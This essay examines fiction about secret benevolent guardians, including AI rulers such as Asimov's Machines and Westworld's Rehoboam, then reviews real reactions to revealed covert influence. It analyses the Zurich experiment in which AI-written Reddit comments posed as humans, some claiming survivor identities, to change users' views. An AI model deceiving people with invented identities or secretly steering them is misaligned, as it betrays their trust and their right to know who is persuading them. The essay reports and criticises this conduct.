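Roberts also asked why so many of his characters had been through trauma. Banks answered that it gave him an excuse to make them do extreme things. He had led an easy life and couldn't imagine doing such things himself, so he had to work out what would drive a person to them. Quilan fits this description. His wife's death makes him willing to kill billions of strangers, so he is a poor guide to how most Chelgrians took the news.

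### One exceptional person decides

Novels and films usually end with a decision. Caleb tells Rehoboam to erase itself, Trevize picks Gaia, and Truman walks through the door. A real population would probably argue for years and never fully agree. Clarke describes something like this in *3001*, where people slowly and reluctantly accept having their brains monitored, but he treats it as background to a plot about seven people in a flat with a computer virus.

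In *Our Favorite Cliché* (2013), David Brin explains why the hero so often acts alone. Readers pay to follow somebody special, and even an ordinary character becomes special when the reader shares only that character's thoughts. A story also needs danger, which competent police would end by taking over from the hero, so writers make society useless. Brin gives the example of a thriller heroine who hides in a motel while gunmen watch the station and the airport. She could walk to the next town, but that would end the novel on page 80.

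Stories about guardians remove helpful institutions in much the same way. Trevize raises the Second Foundation in the council on Terminus, the obvious place to debate it, and the mayor has him arrested. Calvin explains her theory in a private study. The characters who do get to decide are unusual even by the standards of their own worlds. Calvin prefers robots to human beings, Alvin is the first new person in Diaspar for ages, and the Oversoul bred Nafai to hear it.

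Brin suggests a way to test his theory. The writer has to cut the hero off from help if the villain is an ordinary criminal, but not if the villain is overwhelmingly strong, like the aliens in *Independence Day*. The hero is then in danger anyway, so the government can be both capable and good. Guardians seem to follow this rule. Christof controls only a town, so the film has to make every policeman in it an actor. Clarke's monoliths can block out the Sun, and the committee that opposes them is sensible and efficient. Two cases don't prove much, however. Brin also admits that some very successful films, such as *Apollo 13*, show institutions working well, so making society useless is convenient for writers but not necessary.

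He also thinks Western audiences have learned suspicion of authority from the stories they grew up with. Official Soviet science fiction, he says, showed organisations solving problems while individuals played supporting roles. He names no titles, but if he is right, a Soviet Darell might have taken his suspicions to a committee, and Soviet readers would have found that natural. Asimov, Banks, Clarke and Card all wrote for English-speaking readers, so it isn't surprising that they liked the same kind of hero.

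Viewpoint also affects the reader's sympathies. Heath observes that agents of Special Circumstances are the nearest thing to heroes in most of the Culture novels, so readers usually see events from the guardians' point of view. The main character of *Consider Phlebas*, however, fights against the Culture, and Banks told Roberts that he tried very hard to make the Culture look like the villains at the start. A reader who begins with that novel may think worse of the Culture than one who begins with Gurgeh's story.

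### A fault that settles the argument

An author who wants readers to enjoy a revolt can give the guardian a fault that nobody would excuse. Rehoboam keeps people prisoner, and Christof nearly drowns Truman on live television, so viewers don't have to decide whether manipulating Truman kindly would be acceptable. The same method can turn readers against a character who objects to a guardian, as Card does by making Elemak violent.

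Banks said that Joiler Veppers, the villain of *Surface Detail* (2010), "arises out of the needs of the plot". He told Conyers that Veppers is there to do a job and doesn't need any independent existence. Serac may serve the plot in the same way when he beats Dempsey to death. The murder shows viewers how to judge Serac, but it isn't evidence about whether people who secretly steer the world tend to be murderers.

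Secrecy can be a plot device too. Brin points out that the arrogant scientist in a Michael Crichton novel never discusses his invention with hundreds of colleagues, some of whom would catch his mistakes before anybody died. If Serac had published Rehoboam's methods, somebody would probably have noticed that its forecast of Caleb's suicide was helping to cause it.

Secrecy and disaster appear together in fiction partly because the plot needs both. Openness may well prevent mistakes in real life, as Brin believes, but counting the fictional disasters that began with a secret cannot show this.

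### A secret that has to last

A writer who wants to sell another book about a hidden guardian can't let everyone find it in the current one. Asimov says he ended the first Foundation story with a cliffhanger so that John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Astounding*, would have to buy a second. By the late 1940s Asimov had tired of the series, and in "Now You See It—" (1948) he tried to finish it by revealing where the Second Foundation was. Campbell "would have none of that" and made him change the ending and promise one more story.

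That story contains Darell's hunt. If Campbell had accepted the original ending, Asimov might never have written about Anthor's scream, the fifty martyrs or Arcadia's altered mind, and pursuit would be a much less prominent reaction in his work. Asimov wrote his account more than thirty years later, partly to amuse, so he may have exaggerated how hard Campbell pushed him.

Campbell's demand only partly explains the ending Asimov settled on. Asimov had vowed that this story would be the last, so he no longer needed to keep the secret for a sequel. He told readers where the guardians were, but he still let the guardians fool Terminus. Perhaps he liked the twist. The Seldon Plan also had centuries to run, so it would have made little sense for Terminus to wreck it at the end of the story.

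Asimov returned to the *Foundation* series because of his readers and his publisher. Readers wrote to ask for more, and some threatened dire vengeance if he refused. In 1981 the publisher, Doubleday, offered him an advance of $50,000, when his usual advance was about $3,000. He wrote *Foundation's Edge*, which ends with the words "The End (for now)". Asimov admitted that he had left one thing unresolved that pointed to a sequel. Trevize's doubts about choosing Gaia were reasonable, but they also gave him more reason to spend another novel looking for Earth.

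On the 1996 panel with Bear and colleagues, Brin described each new guardian in the saga as a repair to the one before:

1. Psychohistory treats people as molecules, but sooner or later something unpredictable, such as the Mule, will knock the Plan off course.
2. The Second Foundation puts the Plan back on course, but it is a permanent ruling class, which Brin thinks Asimov found unappealing.
3. Robots can rule without founding an aristocracy, but then machines are the masters and humans are the servants.
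4. Galaxia makes humanity something like a god, but it seems to put an end to the adventure of being an individual.

Brin was sure that Asimov would have added another layer if he had lived. Gregory Benford said more bluntly on the same panel that if you fix something with one conspiracy, you will probably need another.

Brin's account doesn't quite match Asimov's. According to Asimov, the story he began in August 1941 already had Seldon setting up two Foundations, so he can't have invented the second one to deal with the Mule, though he may have given it powers over people's minds for that reason. Brin also thinks that Asimov was responding to moral problems in his earlier books, whereas Asimov mostly writes about editors and money. Both could be true, since Doubleday's money explains why there was another novel, and Asimov's second thoughts may explain why it had a different kind of guardian.

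A long series makes it hard for any character's reaction to be final. Readers who approve of the Second Foundation in one book, for example, learn in a later one that someone else was in charge.

Banks also kept his guardians in place. Gizmodo's *Iain M. Banks explains why the Culture will never end* quotes his final interview, in which he said he had deliberately avoided writing a "series-ender". The Culture could have answered the Chelgrians' complaint by disbanding Contact, but Banks would have lost the source of most of his plots.

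### Good-story bias and fictional evidence

These pressures can mislead anyone who uses fiction to predict what people would do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "good-story bias" for the tendency to overrate outcomes that would make a good story and underrate dull ones. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly dies out, without warning and without successors. He thinks such an extinction may be much more probable than human heroes driving off an invasion of monsters or robot warriors, but that it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

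An equally dull story about a hidden guardian might start with an auditor who notices an odd payment. A committee then spends three years on a report, which a third of the public doesn't believe and most of the rest never read. Neither the dullness of this outcome nor the absence of a film about it shows how likely it is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, noticed that people often responded to the subject by bringing up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argues that correcting for particular biases isn't enough, because a story isn't an attempt at analysis. An analyst can assign probabilities to several outcomes and admit to not knowing which will happen, but an author has to pick one. To show what a story would look like if the author didn't pick,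 Yudkowsky sends a hero called Bob Merkelthud into an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20%, and a black discus with 45%.

Asimov had to choose one reaction for Calvin to have to the Machines. He couldn't write that she was 40% likely to be delighted, 35% likely to be horrified and 25% likely to be indifferent. He chose delight, which then looks like a finding about how an expert would react.

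A story is also a long chain of details, each of which could have gone otherwise. Suppose the public has a one in two chance of learning about a guardian, a one in two chance of believing it, and a one in two chance of being angry, and a single person then has a one in ten chance of being able to switch the guardian off. Each step sounds fairly plausible, but if each chance is conditional on the earlier steps, the whole story has a probability of one in eighty. People tend to forget how unlikely it is once it has a short title.

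Yudkowsky thinks fiction does the most serious damage before anyone weighs the evidence. Suppose there are 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely futures. One bit of information is the answer to a yes-or-no question that rules out half of them. Narrowing them to four takes 98 bits, and choosing among those four takes only two more, so nearly all the information is needed to find which possibilities deserve attention. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped those first 98 bits and gone straight to one possibility.

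Stories also influence which questions people ask. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, which he compares to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Asking whether people would welcome a hidden guardian, like Calvin, or hunt it, like Darell, similarly leaves out other possible reactions, such as suing.

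Yudkowsky caught himself making a related mistake. Somebody had argued that Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced character in one of Vernor Vinge's novels, didn't seem very powerful, so Vinge didn't expect people with computers linked to their brains to be much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that Tunç had never had any hardware, because Vinge made him up. Banks's remark that the war on Chel was nearly unique has the same weakness. It is true of the Culture because Banks decided it should be, so it isn't evidence that well-meaning powers seldom cause wars.

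### What the stories are still good for

Yudkowsky's essay uses a story to make its point very well. It doesn't matter that Merkelthud is imaginary, because readers can see for themselves that nobody could write a novel that way. Similarly, we can learn from the philosophers' example of the man who bets his neighbour's savings at the races, even if he never existed.

Brin defends cautionary tales as thought experiments of this sort, and compares them to a stick for testing the ground ahead for quicksand. In *Sci-Fi Warnings and Optimism* (2016), he gives an example from Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war. The film *WarGames* (1983) so disturbed President Reagan that he ordered the country's first high-level investigation of cyber-security, which led to major changes in national and military systems. The film prompted a question, and the investigators presumably answered it by examining real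 computers. Yudkowsky could reply that an equally serious threat might have gone unnoticed because no studio had made a film about it.

A novel can sometimes test a principle better than a philosopher's short example because it has more detail. Asimov needed a girl whose brain waves would look normal for his plot, and the character he created, Arcadia, is a case that Chwang's rule about brainwashing can't resolve. She is a fair test even though the plot required her, because a good rule should cover anyone who might exist.

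But detail can also push readers towards a verdict. One remedy is to retell the story with a single change. For example, "The Evitable Conflict" could follow Villafranca, who resigns without ever hearing Calvin's theory. A reader who approves of the Machines in Calvin's version but not in this one is responding partly to the viewpoint. Readers can also change the guardian, by imagining that Rehoboam had released its prisoners and asking whether Caleb should still have erased it.

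The reasons that characters give don't depend on the characters being real, either. A real person could make Shedemei's complaint about a real power.

A character's claims about facts can reflect what the plot needs. Smith had Kit Kinnison call the truth dangerous to explain why the secret had lasted. It also makes no sense to count the characters who accept their guardians and those who rebel, then treat the result as a survey of real people.

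The stories are evidence about the people who write and read them. In 1966 science fiction fans voted the Foundation series the best of all time. They evidently enjoyed a saga in which a secret group of mind-controllers wins, though that doesn't mean they would have liked to live under its control.

To learn how people usually react to such news, researchers have to study people who really have been secretly influenced. They could still borrow questions from the novels, such as whether people who take the news quietly, as Gurgeh did, have been told everything.

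## How real people react when hidden influence is revealed

Nobody has documented a real society learning that a well-meaning power had secretly steered it for generations, so the nearest evidence comes from smaller deceptions. Researchers have told volunteers that a form was designed to influence them, or that the electric shocks they thought they were giving were fake. Parents have told their grown children that they were adopted. In April 2025, the members of an online debating forum learned that some of the commenters they had been arguing with were computer programs.

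Most of these deceivers wanted to learn something rather than help the people they deceived, so they weren't hidden guardians, though the adoptive parents come closest.

### People who learn that a form was steering them

A nudge influences what people choose by changing how the options are presented, without removing any of them. One common kind is the default, the option that takes effect unless a person chooses another. Some critics think defaults work only on people who don't notice them.

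*Warning* (Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, 2015) tested this with an advance directive, a document that tells doctors what treatment a patient would want if near death and too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers, about 50 years old on average. The paper gives their number as both 758 and 1,027. They filled in a hypothetical directive on which the researchers had already ticked answers that favored either prolonging life or comfort. Some learned about the ticks beforehand and others only afterwards. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

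Among people who had no warning, 46.9% of answers about specific treatments favoured comfort when comfort was the default, and 30.2% did when prolonging life was. The researchers then told them what the form had been designed to do and gave them a blank one to fill in. This time the figures were 47.3% and 36.3%. The gap shrank from about 17 points to 11, so most of the influence remained even after people learned about it and could freely change their answers.

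So if people went on living much as before after discovering a guardian, that wouldn't show that they approved. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the first form may have led people to think of reasons for its default answer. They recorded only what people chose and didn't ask whether anyone minded. The choices were also hypothetical, but in an earlier study by Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues, defaults also influenced the choices that 132 seriously ill patients made in real directives.

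In the thesis *Experiences and Perceptions of Default Nudges*, Michaelsen asked people how being nudged felt. The thesis includes three experiments, run with two colleagues, on a total of 2,083 people. In one, 290 people imagined moving into a new apartment and chose between standard and greener versions of ten appliances. They chose an average of 6.75 green appliances when green was the default and 3.38 when it wasn't. Both groups felt about equally in charge of their decisions, with average ratings of 7.88 and 7.55 on a nine-point scale, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

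In another experiment, which used real money, 1,187 people each got a 20-cent bonus that they could keep or give to hurricane relief. When giving was the default, 44.4% gave, compared with 25.9% when the default was to keep the money. The researchers warned half the participants that the default would probably influence them. These people felt very slightly less in control than the others (7.84 against 7.99). They also saw a little more threat to their freedom of choice (2.85 against 2.51), but hardly anyone objected strongly.

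This reaction is calmer than any in the novels, but almost half of the people who got the warning failed a question about its content. Those who passed weren't angry either, but they had heard about the influence before they chose, so they never discovered it afterwards. Strong anger would also be odd when only 20 cents for hurricane victims was at stake.

### The nudged and the onlookers

In most research on attitudes to nudges, people read a description of a nudge and judge it. They support most common nudges, but they tend to see those that work on automatic thinking, including defaults, as a threat to autonomy. In experiments, however, people who have just made a choice with a default mostly report that they felt free. The comparison is rough because the surveys and experiments dealt with different choices.

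Readers of fiction are onlookers. Someone reading "The Evitable Conflict" sees both Vrasayana's career and the Machine's figures, while Vrasayana sees only a rival factory. Readers may therefore be angrier on a guided character's behalf than the character would be.

The onlookers may still be right. Michaelsen and colleagues consider the possibility of an "autonomy bias", where people see themselves as the source of their own actions unless they have strong evidence to the contrary. Nobody in the apartment experiment could have noticed that the form had doubled the number of green appliances, because each person saw only one version and the effect shows up only when the groups are compared. Homir Munn also felt no different after the Second Foundation had altered his mind.

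Michaelsen concludes that default nudges seem acceptable on current evidence, and recommends that policymakers routinely measure how people experience them. These measurements would identify nudges that people hate, but could miss one that works so smoothly that nobody has complaints.

### Milgram's volunteers

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram of Yale University recruited people for what he said was a study of memory. He told them to give a man in the next room a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake. The man was playing a part and received no shocks. In the first version Milgram published, 26 of the 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage.

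Milgram later sent his participants a questionnaire. About 84% of those who replied were glad or very glad to have taken part, 15% were neutral, and just over 1% were sorry. He came to regard the participants' acceptance as the main moral justification for the experiment, but they gave this consent after the fact, and he collected it himself.

The questionnaire came with a report on the experiment and its results, and a person who has just learned that he was willing to electrocute a stranger has a strong motive to believe that some good came of it. Participants were also answering a question about whether they were glad, which is different from approving of the deception. The man whose kidnappers made him miss a doomed flight was glad too. Gina Perry, who interviewed participants and searched Milgram's archives for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), found that many volunteers had gone home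 without learning that the shocks were fake, and some waited months to find out. The truth was much better news than what they had believed, so part of their gladness may have been relief.

In 1988 the psychologist Larry Christensen reviewed later surveys of less alarming experiments and likewise concluded that participants generally don't mind being deceived. But most of them were students who had signed up for a psychology experiment, so unlike the people on Terminus, they had at least agreed to let a psychologist do something to them for an hour.

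### Adults who learn that they were adopted

Adoptive parents who hide an adoption usually mean well, and they keep the secret for years with other people's help. Amanda Baden and colleagues surveyed 254 adult adoptees in a study published in 2019. Those who had learned of their adoption at age three or later reported more distress and less satisfaction with life than those who had learned earlier, even after the researchers accounted for how long each person had known.

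Age three is surprisingly young for the difference to appear. The survey can't show that the delay caused the distress, because families that keep this secret may differ in other ways, and unhappy adoptees may be more willing to answer questions about adoption. Still, the result is very different from Milgram's.

People who learn as adults that they were adopted often describe feeling betrayed, and some discover that half their relatives knew. Much like Truman, they then have to work out which of their memories to trust. Yet many had loving parents. An adoptee can consistently be thankful for her upbringing and furious about the lie, because her parents could have raised her the same way without lying. A hidden guardian usually can't separate its care from its secrecy so easily. The Second Foundation, for example, believed it had to hide to do its work at all.

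Parents who keep quiet generally want to spare the child's feelings, which was also Susan Calvin's explanation for the Machines' silence. If waiting does cause distress, this reason for secrecy gets weaker with time. Confessing also gets harder each year, because the parents have to explain the previous years of silence as well.

### The experiment on r/ChangeMyView

People on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas.

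In some conditions of the experiment, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. One account posed as a survivor of statutory rape, and another as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that remained public in *How Far Did They Go?* and found that 43% claimed some personal identity or experience.

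On March 17, after the experiment had ended, the researchers disclosed it in writing to the forum's volunteer moderators, as their ethics approval required. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and explained that telling people would have made the study unworkable. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling the members. In their announcement on April 26, forty days after they had found out, they wrote, "You have a right to know about this experiment" (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

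The announcement drew about 1,500 comments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) found that trust was a recurring theme. Sara Gilbert, who directs research on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether members would now believe they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Some of the unwitting participants publicly asked the researchers' university to investigate and apologise, according to the journal *Science*.

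The experiment was already over by the time of the outcry, but the outcry stopped the paper. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. It also defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed some of the commission's recommendations. Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reported that the company had also threatened legal action. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that the researchers then apologised again and promised not to publish and to stop using the data.

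The university was weighing harm against knowledge. The moderators thought there was harm too, but they also said that even a well-designed study conducted this way would have been wrong, and that people hadn't come to the forum to be experimented on, so showing that nobody was hurt wouldn't have answered them. They said they would have refused if the researchers had asked. The researchers therefore had the same two reasons for secrecy as the Second Foundation, since openness would have spoiled the method and the moderators would have said no.

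A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report suggested that the researchers could have asked the members whether they would accept some deceptive posts for research, without saying when or by whom. The reader suspected that the members would have refused that as well. The proposal is close to Thompson's idea that citizens can publicly approve a policy of secrecy.

Another reader asked why it mattered who wrote the comments if they were persuasive. It may not matter much for a pure argument, since the poster can check the logic. But a man who changes his mind about abuse because a supposed survivor told him what it was like has relied on something that never happened. Once he finds out, he has lost his evidence, and he may need to reconsider his new opinion even if it is correct.

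Most of the angry people were probably onlookers, because the comments that Jaidka and Ahmed studied appeared in only 1,515 discussions on a forum with millions of members. A survey of the people who awarded the 137 deltas would be more useful than all the comments on the announcement. Some of them may have felt humiliated, and others may have decided that the argument was good anyway.

### Confessing and being caught

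The Culture confessed its interference to the Chelgrians, whereas Christof kept lying until Truman's boat hit the wall of the set. Recent experiments on the use of AI at work give some idea of whether confessing helps.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) used 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people to test how much people trusted someone, such as a professor or a manager, who had used AI for a task. Trust fell when the person admitted it, and it made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that gentler wording, such as saying that a human had checked the output, didn't prevent the fall. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the person, which Schilke calls "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

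In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long and colleagues found something similar with public health messages. Disclosing the use of AI preserved the institution's credibility, while revealing it afterward substantially damaged the source's trustworthiness. When nobody mentioned AI, people reading professional-quality messages didn't suspect it.

Anyone who cares only about being trusted then has an incentive to gamble on keeping the secret. Suppose, using invented numbers, that trust stands at 100 if the secret holds, 85 after a confession and 70 after being caught. Silence is the better bet as long as the chance of being caught is below 50%. With a 1% chance each year, the total chance passes 50% after 69 years. A secret that had to last a thousand years, like the Seldon Plan, would have about a one in 23,000 chance of never being discovered. Confession therefore looks better the longer a guardian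 intends to hide.

The experiments may not carry over well to guardians, because the complaint is different. Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, used written interviews and further experiments to investigate why trust falls. They found that people see a worker who uses AI as less typical, then as less committed to the job, and then as less authentic. Nobody makes that complaint about the Second Foundation. The researchers call these doubts about legitimacy, meaning whether conduct seems proper to those judging it, so their measure is closer to accepted legitimacy than to deserved legitimacy. PsyPost's *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* also notes that the loss of trust could shrink as people get used to AI, but it is hard to see why people would get used to being secretly ruled in the same way.

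It is also hard to say whether the Zurich researchers confessed or were caught. They themselves told the moderators, but the members heard it from the moderators, who were already angry. When a guardian confesses to one person, as Daneel did to Trevize, everyone else may still feel that it was caught.

### What seems to affect the reaction

These cases differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause for the reactions. The default forms steered people for a few minutes, the Reddit accounts operated for four months, and some adoptive parents kept their secret for decades. The reactions get worse in roughly that order, but the stakes also rise. Hiding an adoption for a week would presumably do little damage, and a default on a pension form that had cost people money for thirty years might annoy them a good deal.

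People's reactions depend partly on whether the influence caused harm and whether the truth is better or worse than what they had believed. The truth was better for Milgram's volunteers, who learned that they hadn't hurt anybody. It can be worse for an adoptee, who learns that her family history isn't hers.

The chance to refuse probably matters too. A person who disliked the green dishwasher could tick a box to get the ordinary one, and Milgram's volunteers could walk out, as some did. The Reddit users could ignore a comment, but they couldn't stop a program from searching their old posts for their age and politics, because they didn't know about it. A child has no such choice. People complained least where refusing was easiest, but those cases also gave them the least reason to complain.

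None of this shows how people would react to a ruler. No professor or parent in these studies governed a population, and most of the participants could forget the study the same day. Even if 84% of a planet were glad of its guardian, that would only measure how many people accepted its legitimacy. The people who were angry could also turn to someone else. The moderators could complain to a university and Reddit could call its lawyers, and the researchers had to answer both. People angry at an exposed Oversoul would have had no higher authority to complain to.
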